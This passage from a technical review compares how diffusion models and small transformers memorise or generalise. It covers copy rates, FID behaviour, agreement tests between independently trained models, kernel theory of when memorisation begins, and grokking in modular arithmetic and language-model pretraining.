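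The training and held-out losses separated before the first copies appeared, and the number of steps this took was also proportional to N. Favero and colleagues, as well as Marion and Wu, define the start of memorisation as the point where the losses separate, so their onset times are not directly comparable with times based on copies.

Favero and colleagues used a much larger network, with about half a billion parameters, and between 2,048 and 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. They trained for 262,144 steps with 128 images per step, or about 16,000 passes through the smallest dataset and 2,000 through the largest. The losses again separated after a time roughly proportional to N. A line fitted to runs with at most 2,048 images predicted the separation time at N = 16,384 to within 12%. By the end of training, copy rates ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for smaller ones.

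The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the time the losses separated, and it was producing no copies then. A network with far more parameters than training images can therefore generate good new images if training stops early enough. This score is not comparable with the 35.1 for CelebA because the images and reference sets differ.

Marion and Wu also trained networks of 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. More data delayed memorisation, slowed the later rise in the copy rate, and improved the best quality that a model reached before memorising. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but reached better quality before they did, so early memorisation does not imply poor quality beforehand. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best quality.

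### What a late change in FID can mean

In a typical run with 2,048 training images and about 93 million parameters, FID improved, worsened and then improved again. Marion and Wu call this a double descent because the score falls twice. Another measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, followed the same pattern. They had expected FID to improve until memorisation began and then to worsen.

The scores against training images and unseen test images rose and fell together. Ordinary overfitting would have made them diverge, so it does not explain the double descent.

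Marion and Wu considered whether the model learns broad structure and fine detail at different speeds. When they split the losses by noise level, they found no pattern to support this, and the cause of the double descent remains unknown. They did not see one in similar experiments on ImageNet.

The three studies disagree about what happens to FID late in training.

| Study | Data and N | Network | Course of FID |
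|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Greyscale faces, 128 to 32,768 | 4 million parameters | Improves, then described as flat, including after copying starts |
| Favero and colleagues | CIFAR-10, run with 16,384 | About 500 million parameters | Improves until the losses separate, then worsens |
| Marion and Wu | CIFAR-10, run with 2,048 | About 93 million parameters | Improves, worsens, then improves again |

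Some of the disagreement may come from how long the runs lasted and how closely the researchers looked at the curves. Marion and Wu point out that the CelebA results also contain a double descent, clearest at N = 1,024, that Bonnaire and colleagues do not discuss. The run by Favero and colleagues may have ended before a second improvement could begin, as its copy rate had reached only 1%, while the smaller datasets led to much more copying.

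Favero and colleagues attribute the worse FID to a loss of diversity as the model memorises. Copying alone is unlikely to explain the worse score, because only 1% of outputs counted as copies. Their reference set also contained all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 16,384 used for training, so evenly distributed copies would have matched it well. The model may have begun to produce near-copies that the ratio test missed, or to overproduce common features, as the grammar and face models did.

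If the copy rate rises while FID improves late in training, the improvement is weak evidence that the model's new images are getting better, because it could come from the copies, the other images or both. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID is therefore risky, since the lowest value may come from the second improvement. Marion and Wu avoid this risk by measuring a run's best quality only before its losses separate. A late worsening in FID is also ambiguous, because it can occur with few or no copies.

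Marion and Wu list finding a measure that can distinguish copying from generalisation as an open problem. Precision and recall separately estimate image quality and coverage of the true distribution, but they help only in part and lack formal guarantees. Marion and Wu also suggest testing text-to-image models on prompts that were not in the training data. Like a held-out question, an unseen prompt requires a specific output, so a copied image is useful only if it happens to fit. But an unseen prompt may still describe an image in the training set.

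### Two models with no images in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues developed a test that needs neither a rule nor a copy threshold. They divided a collection of photographs into two non-overlapping sets, trained a network on each, and had both networks generate images from the same noise. The images should match if both networks have learned the same general structure, but differ if the outputs depend on memorised photographs.

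The researchers trained pairs of networks, each with 7.6 million parameters, on separate sets of between one and 100,000 CelebA faces at 80 × 80 pixels. They first removed near-duplicates, because two networks could otherwise produce matching images by memorising the same face. With up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble their closest training images. The researchers found the same change with images of bedrooms and with a different type of network.

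Favero and colleagues repeated the test throughout training, using two separate sets of 2,048 CelebA photographs. The two models generated nearly identical faces until about when their losses separated. After that, their outputs grew less alike, and each model's faces moved closer to its own training set. So the same pair of models can pass the test early in training and fail it later, even at a fixed dataset size.

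Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the drift began sooner, while the held-out loss was still falling. This result is an average over all pairs of 15 models, and individual runs varied considerably, so a small early drift could be hard to see in a single pair. Their smaller datasets, of 1,024 faces each, may also have made the drift begin earlier relative to the lowest held-out loss, as smaller datasets did with their artificial grammar.

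They also gave pairs of denoisers the same noisy photographs. At first, the denoisers disagreed as much about training photographs as about unseen ones. Once their outputs began to drift apart, the amount of disagreement depended on whether a photograph came from one of the training sets. This confirms that the drift reflected the particular photographs used in training.

#### Why agreement does not show that a model is right

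The test measures variance, which is how much a model would change if it were trained on a different sample. It does not measure bias, the error that remains once the choice of sample no longer affects the model. Kadkhodaie and colleagues state that their definition of generalisation is "agnostic to model bias". Suppose two generators each always produced the average face in their training set. With 100,000 photographs in each set, the two averages would be almost identical, so the generators would agree almost perfectly despite being useless.

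A real network's design can also cause errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied the same random permutation to the pixels of 100,000 face images. This removes no information, so an ideal denoiser would do as well as on ordinary faces, because it could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and rearrange them again. The network did much worse, because its design favours patterns among neighbouring pixels.

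Another experiment used a network trained on 100,000 images of a disk that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps only changes that correspond to those five properties. The network also kept some wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, so it left some of the noise in the image. Two such networks trained on different disk images would probably make the same mistake and agree with each other.

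Two models can agree even when both have missed some of the rules. The clearest evidence comes from the artificial grammar that was too deep for its training set. Two models trained on separate strings had too little data to learn the top two levels of rules, but they agreed until memorisation began because they had learned the same lower levels. Favero and colleagues draw a parallel with their face generators, which produced inconsistent faces while they still agreed. With photographs, nobody can count the rules that both models have missed.

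Disagreement does not prove copying either. Even with 100,000 training photographs, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found pairs of generation runs that started from the same noise, separated about halfway through and ended on different faces. A small difference between two networks can determine which face a run produces. A researcher who attributes disagreement to memorisation also has to show that each model's outputs are moving towards its own training set.

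### Memorisation without copies

Kaiser and Kollmann use the term "structural memorisation" for a systematic difference in how a model handles training and unseen data, whether or not any output is a copy. The growing gap between training and held-out loss in their image generators is one example. They also looked for a bias towards the training data during generation, when there is no correct clean image to calculate a loss against.

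The researchers took partly denoised images from generation runs on ImageNet and recorded the denoiser's estimate of each finished image. They used a separate network, DINOv2, to convert the estimates into features. For each estimate, they calculated the average similarity to its 20 closest training images of the same class, then subtracted the average similarity to its 20 closest unseen images of that class. A positive result means the estimate is closer to the training data than to the unseen images.

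The difference was positive and grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the unseen images did not fall. The outputs were becoming more like real photographs in general, but their similarity to the training photographs was increasing more. A fixed mismatch between the two sets of reference images could make the difference positive, but is less likely to explain why the difference grew during training.

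This result is easy to miss with the usual measures. Averaging over 20 neighbours can reveal a general shift towards the training set that is too small to make any output a copy. Fidelity can improve while this shift grows, so a late gain in quality may come partly from details of the training images even if the copy rate is zero.

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss does not rule out copying. Garnier-Brun and colleagues demonstrated this without a neural network, using strings from an artificial grammar. Their simple model could only take a training string and replace some of its symbols at random, with one setting for how often it did so. At the setting with the lowest held-out loss, the outputs were already much closer to the training strings than new strings from the grammar would be. Held-out loss measures how much probability a model gives to unseen examples, and it does not directly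 penalise outputs for being too close to the training set.

Kaiser and Kollmann also tested what makes the loss gap larger. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into varying numbers of classes and trained models to generate an image from a given class. With more classes, and so fewer images in each, the gap grew and moved towards higher noise levels. They expect the effect to be strongest in text-to-image models, where a detailed caption may apply to very few training images.

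The gap became much smaller when they had a denoiser process small patches of an image separately and then joined the results. They conclude that models tend to memorise relationships between distant parts of an image, which are more specific to individual photographs than local textures are. This fits the grammar results, in which models with too little data learned the short-range rules and reproduced the long-range ones only by copying. But a small patch also gives the denoiser less information for identifying a training photograph, so the experiment does not establish that long-range relationships are harder to learn.

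## Why copying takes longer as the dataset grows

In parity puzzles, artificial grammars and photographs, the training time before copying starts grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, N. Once there is enough data, the time a model needs to learn the rule or reach its best image quality hardly depends on N. Favero and colleagues found the same delay in text. They trained a masked diffusion language model with about 165 million parameters on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 256 characters long. The number of steps before the training and held-out losses separated was nearly proportional to the number of passages.

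The training of real networks is too complicated to calculate exactly, so several groups have studied simpler models that they can solve. In these models, copying takes longer as the dataset grows because the training loss is an average over N examples, which gives each example a weight of only 1/N.

### Fast and slow components

In the solvable models, the output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and training changes only the weights. Gradient descent on a squared error then acts separately on different components of the error. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which sets how fast it shrinks. After training time τ, the fraction that remains is

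e^(−λτ).

Here τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By τ = 5, a component with λ = 1 has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, while one with λ = 0.001 retains 99.5%.

A small example shows how the eigenvalues depend on N. Suppose a model fits one number for each of N examples, predicting w + bᵢ for example i. All the examples share the weight w, but the offset bᵢ affects only example i. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. Every example contributes to the gradient for w, and the average of these contributions stays about the same as N grows. Only example i contributes to the gradient for bᵢ, so averaging divides that gradient by N.

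The eigenvalue is 1 + 1/N for the average error and 1/N for the differences between examples. With N = 1,000, the average error falls to 1% of its starting value by τ = 4.6, but the differences take until τ = 4,605 to fall that far. With N = 2,000, the time for the average error is still 4.6, while the time for the differences doubles to 9,210.

A denoiser has to learn both the structure that the training examples share and the corrections that pull its output towards particular examples. All N training examples contribute to the gradient for the shared structure, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on N. Only one example contributes to the gradient for each correction, so learning that correction takes time proportional to N.

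### Random features and kernels

Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out in full for a random-features model, a network with two layers. The first layer computes p features using fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features into an output. The training data are N random points from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the calculation assumes that N, p and d are all large.

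When p is much larger than N, the eigenvalues fall into three groups. About d are large and do not depend on N. About N, one for each training example, are much smaller. The rest affect neither the training loss nor the held-out loss. While the components with large eigenvalues shrink, both losses fall and the model approaches the true score. Later, as the components with small eigenvalues shrink, the training loss keeps falling but the held-out loss rises. This second stage takes longer than the first by a factor proportional to N/d.

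Favero and colleagues reached a similar result for a broader class, kernel models, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. A kernel is a function that gives how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Favero and colleagues assumed that this effect depends only on the distance between the two inputs.

They split the score of the finite training set into two parts. The first is the true score, which does not depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. The second is the difference between the two, which near each training example is mainly a pull towards that example. They then calculated the average eigenvalue of the components that make up such a pull. It is proportional to σ^ν/N, which gives

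memorisation time ≳ N/σ^ν.

The sign ≳ means "at least of the order of", N is the number of training examples, and σ is the noise level. The exponent ν describes how quickly the kernel falls from its peak as two inputs move apart. It is 1 for wide ReLU networks and 2 for random features, so halving the noise level doubles the time in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

The noise level matters because the pull must point in opposite directions on opposite sides of an example. At low noise, the two sides are so close that the kernel barely distinguishes them, and a training step on one side partly undoes a step on the other.

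Favero and colleagues checked the dependence on N and σ in networks with one hidden layer. It held when the hidden features stayed nearly fixed, as the theory assumes, and when they changed during training.

The formula gives a lower bound on how long the slowest part of each correction takes to learn, so it does not give the step at which the first copies appear. It also assumes that the noise is much smaller than the distance between training examples. But when Dodson and colleagues swapped networks partway through generation, they found that medium noise levels determined whether the output was a copy. At those levels, the regions around different examples can overlap, and the calculation no longer applies. The formula is consistent with their finding in one respect, because it implies that a model learns the corrections sooner at higher noise.

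### Overfitting long before copying

These calculations concern the score and the loss, but a model can overfit without copying. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues proved this for very wide networks. Their networks are kernel models with N proportional to the number of dimensions d, and training passes through three phases.

In the first phase, which takes time of order d, the model learns the covariance of the data, meaning how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It learns the directions with the most variation first. The held-out error reaches its minimum and then begins to rise.

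In the second phase, the training loss approaches zero, and the model loses what it had learned about the covariance. This happens because the model has a shared linear part and a separate correction for each training example, similar to w and bᵢ in the small example. The training loss can reach zero if the shared part treats the whole input as noise and the corrections cancel the resulting error around each training example. The corrections do not apply to new images, so the model treats these images entirely as noise.

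In the third phase, the model approaches the ideal denoiser for the training set and copies training examples. Its error on held-out data is then twice as high as in the second phase.

The error doubles because two unrelated images are almost at right angles in high dimensions. Suppose the average image is zero. In the second phase, the model estimates any new clean image x as zero, so the squared error is the squared length of x. In the third phase, it estimates x as the nearest training image y, so the squared error is the squared length of x − y. Because x and y are almost at right angles, this is close to the squared length of x plus the squared length of y. These two squared lengths are about equal on average, so the error is about twice what it was in the second phase.

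The table gives the errors for a simple case in which every coordinate of the data has a variance of 1, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the noisy image is an equal mixture of image and noise. Each error is the average squared error per coordinate in the model's estimate of the noise. A model that always estimated zero noise would have an error of 1.

| Phase | Training time | Estimate for a new image | Held-out error |
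|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Of order d | Based on the learned covariance | 0.5 at best |
| Overfitted without copying | Longer, but polynomial in d | Blank | 1 |
| Copying | Longer than any power of d | Nearest training image | 2 |

In this theory, as in the random-features model, the corrections around training examples start to form after a time of order N. Overfitting starts at that time, and copying comes far later. Strictly speaking, these models therefore explain why the time to overfitting, rather than copying, is proportional to N.

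In image generators, the two events are much closer together than the kernel theory predicts. In the face generators of Bonnaire and colleagues, both times were proportional to N. This may be because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so a generation run is more likely to pass close to a training image. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues exclude such data. They also train a separate model for each noise level, whereas a real diffusion model uses the same weights for all of them.

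Their proof that the outputs stay Gaussian also covers less of training than their results on the loss. It applies to training times up to just below d^(7/6), which includes the beginning of overfitting. They expect the outputs to stay Gaussian throughout the second phase.

### When a model is too small to copy

A small enough model never copies, however long it trains. In the random-features model, this happens when the number of training examples, N, exceeds the number of features, p, because the model then cannot represent a separate pull towards every example. Some gap between the training and held-out losses remains, but it is much smaller.

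Bonnaire and colleagues looked for a similar limit in face generators with one to sixteen million parameters. For each network, they found the smallest training set that produced no copies by the time FID had settled, then repeated the test after three and eight times as many steps. The required size increased each time. They expect this size to level off at the network's capacity limit, but their runs did not reach that point. Finding no copies at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that a network is too small to copy, since it might start copying with more training.

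A high learning rate may also prevent copying. Marion and Wu cite a proof that gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharply curved for its learning rate. The minimum at which a denoiser copies its training data is usually sharp, so a high learning rate can keep the model from reaching it.

#### Why larger models overfit badly

In ordinary regression, very large models can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. As the number of parameters grows, error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and falls again, sometimes below its first minimum. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* examines why large diffusion models do not benefit in the same way.

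The researchers gave each of the N training examples a fixed number m of noisy versions and trained random-features models of different sizes to convergence. The held-out loss began to rise when the number of features p reached about N, regardless of m. It peaked when p reached about N × m, where the model has just enough weights to fit every noisy version exactly, and fell again at larger p.

With m = 1, which corresponds to ordinary regression, the loss ended up below its first minimum. With m = 2, larger models already ended up worse, which the researchers call malign overfitting. Fitting many noisy versions of each image teaches a large model to handle new noise well, but only on the training images. The model approaches the ideal denoiser for the training set, which copies those images.

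The researchers also split the held-out error into variance and bias. Beyond the peak, the variance fell, as it does in regression, but the bias kept rising before levelling off. Extra capacity cannot remove this bias, because it comes from training the model towards the wrong target.

In practice, diffusion models are trained on each image with about 2,000 different draws of noise, so the peak lies at very large model sizes. Most would therefore be on the rising part of the curve if training ran to the end. Image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on 2,048 faces with eight fixed draws of noise per face, showed a similar rise, peak and high plateau.

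The result changed when the researchers stopped each network at its lowest held-out loss. That loss fell steadily as networks grew, and the large networks did better than any small network trained to the end. FID did not improve as steadily with size, so the stopping point with the lowest held-out loss may not give the best images. Still, these results do not support using a small network just to prevent copying, because a large one learns more before it starts to overfit.

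### Where a hard rule fits in

The solvable models explain why more data delays overfitting, but not how long a network takes to learn a rule such as parity. The time needed to learn the shared structure doesn't depend on the dataset size N, but does depend on that structure's eigenvalue, which may be very small.

Bonnaire and colleagues link the long delay before copying to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They describe the score of the training set as having a smooth part, close to the true score, and a rapidly varying part that depends on the particular examples. If the true score is smooth, spectral bias tends to make the network generalise before it copies.

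For parity, the true score is not smooth in this sense, because flipping any single pixel breaks the rule. Spectral bias therefore slows rule learning as well as copying, and it does not by itself determine which comes first.

For kernel models that treat all pixels alike, counting gives a rough estimate of how large N must be for the model to learn the rule before it fits individual examples. To correct a pixel in a parity group, a denoiser needs the product of the other G − 1 pixels. The kernel spreads a limited total weight equally over all products of that size, so each has an eigenvalue of roughly one divided by the number of such products. A correction around one example has a weight of 1/N. By this estimate, the model learns the rule first only if N is larger than the number of products.

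The table compares this estimate for the 36-pixel parity images, with N = 4,096, with the results from the standard diffusion transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on those images.

| G | Pixels in each product | Number of possible products | Kernel estimate | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36 | Learns the rule first | Learned |
| 3 | 2 | 630 | Learns the rule first | Learned |
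| 4 | 3 | 7,140 | Overfits first | Learned |
| 6 | 5 | 376,992 | Overfits first | Learned in two of three runs |
| 9 | 8 | 30.3 million | Overfits first | Not learned |

The estimate leaves out constants that depend on the kernel, so it gives no clear answer for G = 4. But at G = 6 the number of products is 92 times N, and the transformer still learned the rule in most runs. The estimate also agrees with a result from supervised learning that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues cite. With about d^ℓ examples, a kernel model of this kind learns at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. When N is proportional to d, it can therefore learn only linear structure, which is why their generator produces only Gaussian output.

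A real network can do better because its features change during training. A transformer can learn which pixels belong to the same group and ignore the others. But in experiments by Barak and colleagues, the number of steps needed to learn parity still rose steeply with the number of bits, even for networks that learned their own features. No solved model yet predicts how long this learning takes in a diffusion transformer, so the theory cannot explain why it succeeds at G = 6 and fails at G = 9.

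Judging by the kernel models, a late rise in accuracy is likely to come from copying when the rule's eigenvalue is smaller than those of the corrections around single examples. The model then fits the examples first, and any copies raise its accuracy before it has learned the rule. A larger training set shrinks the corrections' eigenvalues without changing the rule's, so the model can learn the rule first instead. In a real network, learned features would change the training set size at which this happens.

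### Training steps or repeated examples?

Researchers disagree about whether the start of copying depends on how many times the network has trained on each example. The parity experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that it does, because copying began after a similar number of repetitions per example at different dataset sizes.

Every run used 256 images per step, so the number of viewings per example was 256 × steps / N, where N is the number of examples in the dataset. With a constant batch size, copying after a fixed number of viewings is the same as copying after a number of steps proportional to N, so the parity experiments cannot distinguish the two.

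Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether copying begins once a network has trained on each example a fixed number of times. They used the whole dataset in every step, so after 10,000 steps a network had trained on each example 10,000 times, however large the dataset. With between 128 and 512 faces, the number of steps before copying began was proportional to the size of the dataset. A network trained on 512 faces therefore needed about four times as many passes over each face as one trained on 128. They found the same proportionality in a small network trained on up to 4,096 points from a mixture of two Gaussians.

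Favero and colleagues varied the batch size from small batches to the whole dataset, and the training step at which memorisation began hardly changed. They conclude that the total number of steps matters, and call it a misconception that memorisation depends on repeating examples.

The eigenvalue argument predicts this result for plain gradient descent. When batches of B examples are drawn from a dataset of N, each example appears in a fraction B/N of the steps and has a weight of 1/B in the gradient when it does. Its average weight per step is therefore 1/N, whatever the batch size.

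Marion and Wu found the opposite on CIFAR-10. For batches of 16 to 128 images, the number of steps before the losses separated was inversely proportional to batch size. A network with batches eight times as large began to memorise after about an eighth as many steps, and so after about the same number of viewings. When they adjusted the step count for batch size, the later rise in copying also looked much the same.

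The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement. Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Larger batches make the gradients less noisy, so Adam divides by a smaller number and moves further in the useful direction. If noise dominates the gradients, the effective speed should grow with the square root of the batch size. An eightfold increase in batch size would then cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.8, too little to account for the eightfold reduction.

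Bonnaire and colleagues also tested Adam on the Gaussian mixture, and the number of steps before copying started was still proportional to N. But they used the whole dataset in every step, so that test does not show how Adam behaves with small batches. Marion and Wu tested batches of only up to 128 images, from datasets of at least 2,048. Larger batches might speed up memorisation under Adam only up to a certain size.

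The full-batch results show that, at least in those settings, the number of times a network sees each example does not by itself determine when copying starts. Repetition may still matter, since the networks in all of these experiments saw each example many times before copying it.

The next table lists what each explanation predicts for the step at which copying begins, with the learning rate held constant.

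| Change to the experiment | If viewings per example matter | If steps relative to N matter |
|---|---|---|
| Larger N, same batch size | Later, in proportion to N | Later, in proportion to N |
| Larger batch, same N | Earlier, in inverse proportion to batch size | No change |
| Whole dataset in each step, larger N | No change | Later, in proportion to N |
| Same images in each step, several noisy versions of each | Earlier | No change |

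Duplicating some examples would not show which of the two explanations is right. If the training set contains an image eight times, the network trains on it eight times as often, but the image also has eight times the weight in the loss. Both explanations therefore predict that the network will copy it sooner.

The last design in the table is the most direct test, because it increases the number of viewings without changing which images contribute to a step or how much weight each has. It also makes the gradients less noisy, so researchers would need to run it with both plain gradient descent and Adam. If copying started earlier only with Adam, the optimiser would be the more likely cause. The parity puzzles would suit this test because their copies are exact matches.

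## Small transformers that memorise before or after they learn a rule

A late rise in accuracy can also come from learning the rule. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and learns the rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described this in small transformers that answered arithmetic questions.

The questions used modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. Power and colleagues gave each number its own symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. In their best-known run, they trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of all division questions modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out questions, it improved little until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get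 almost all of them right.

Copying whole examples cannot explain the gain, because these questions were held out of training. A model could answer 3 + 5 by recalling 5 + 3, but if the training set contains 30% of all sums, this shortcut works for only about 30% of the held-out ones. It does not work for division.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of the questions in one task, which combined permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. The network failed to learn some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training questions within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

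### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network had learned to place numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and to add them by adding their angles. A number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers with the identity

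cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. One unit is 360°/7, or 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle of 2. The possible answers then score as follows:

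| Answer c | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 |

Modulo 113, the points are so close together that with any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network avoided this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

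Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the network was not relying on a stored table of sums.

### The rule forms before accuracy rises

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track it through training with two measures. The restricted loss measures how well the rule works alone, using only the five frequencies in the network's output. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums to see how well it could do without the rule.

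| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network came to rely on the rule even for sums it had already memorised. This change did not show up in its accuracy, which was already perfect on the training sums and still poor on the held-out sums. Nanda and colleagues concluded that held-out accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

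Both measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so a researcher can calculate them only after training. They also apply to only one algorithm, and they do not predict when accuracy will rise.

### Why weight decay can favour a rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network which already has perfect training accuracy from memorising goes on to learn the rule because the rule achieves the same result with smaller weights. The training loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually requires larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore favours efficient circuits (mechanisms inside the network), meaning those that produce high confidence from small weights. If the rule is slower to learn but more efficient, the network memorises first and then gradually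 replaces the memorised answers.

Efficiency also depends on the number of training examples, N. As N grows, a circuit that stores answers has to hold more of them, while a circuit that adds correctly can stay the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, weight decay favours memorisation.

Varma and colleagues tested this with addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the number of training examples, N, grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the trigonometric rule did not.

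The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. The researchers trained networks on all the sums, then continued training on only some of them. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100% to near zero. They called this loss ungrokking. The drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. This fits the theory, because stronger weight decay affects both circuits without changing which is more efficient.

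Near the critical training-set size, a network may end up with a mixture of memorisation and rule learning. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with middling held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues' theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits.

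### What later research has changed

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. Once a network answers every training question correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. The scores eventually grow so far apart that the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1. The loss on that question is then zero, and the training signal from the correct answer disappears.

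The researchers replaced softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked modular addition, parity and a small set of handwritten digits without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially. This shows that grokking does not require shrinking weights, as earlier accounts had suggested it did. It does not refute the efficiency argument, which concerns confidence relative to the size of the weights. When the researchers also removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, the networks generalised without the delay.

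The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Prieto and colleagues eliminated it by changing only how they encoded the numbers. They gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input, which made memorising harder, and training and held-out accuracy rose together.

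Model size also matters. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared the time small transformers took to learn modular division with the time they took to memorise an equal number of random answers. They first estimated that a network can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, so at that rate a network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to store it.

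Networks somewhat above this size could have memorised the answers, but only slowly, and they learned the rule with no delay. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 passes to memorise random answers, while one with ten times the necessary capacity needs about 37. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but this speed-up was smaller than the one for memorising, so networks beyond a certain size memorised the answers first.

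Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the network size where the two times are equal. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes were almost perfectly correlated, although the predictions were about 48% too high. The formulas also implied that no network of any size would consistently grok if the modulus, and therefore the dataset, were large enough. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten of its runs. Their results on network depth were inconclusive.

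Later work still finds the trigonometric mechanism, but its details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers use only a few frequencies, while comparable networks without attention use every available one. Changing the training settings can also produce a different circuit. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image diffusion model grokked addition with pictures of numbers and used the same trigonometric identities. Each number had only one picture in that experiment, so each sum had one correct image, which made the task closer to answering a question than to generating freely.

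### Claims about language-model pretraining

Evidence for grokking in large language models is weaker. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters that routes each input through a selection of smaller networks called experts. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value, then compared the timing of memorisation with benchmark scores in mathematics, code, common sense and science. Scores tended to rise after the loss on related passages had levelled off, at different times for different groups of passages, a pattern they call local grokking.

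Li and colleagues' definition of memorisation is much looser than the one in the arithmetic experiments. OLMoE saw most of its training data only about once, so its loss on a passage could be low before it had trained on that passage. They acknowledge that this low loss reflects what the model learned from other text. They also grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct, so each group's accuracy had to jump at that checkpoint. Whether a delay appears therefore depends on which passages they paired with which questions.

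Li and colleagues also found that related passages came to use more similar sequences of experts after the model's loss on them had levelled off. This similarity correlated with benchmark scores, with coefficients above 0.92 in absolute value. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training can correlate strongly.

Another objection, raised in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone. That paper instead traces delayed gains in grammar across pretraining checkpoints, using pairs of slightly different sentences in which only one is grammatical.

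*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that language models trained on repeated data sometimes got worse and then improved again, and suggests that the later improvement may resemble grokking. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether it does, because the models trained on artificial grammars also recovered from a dip by copying.

### When the general method comes first

On other tasks, transformers start with a general method and later replace it with memorised information. Many of these tasks involve in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from examples in its input, without changing its weights.

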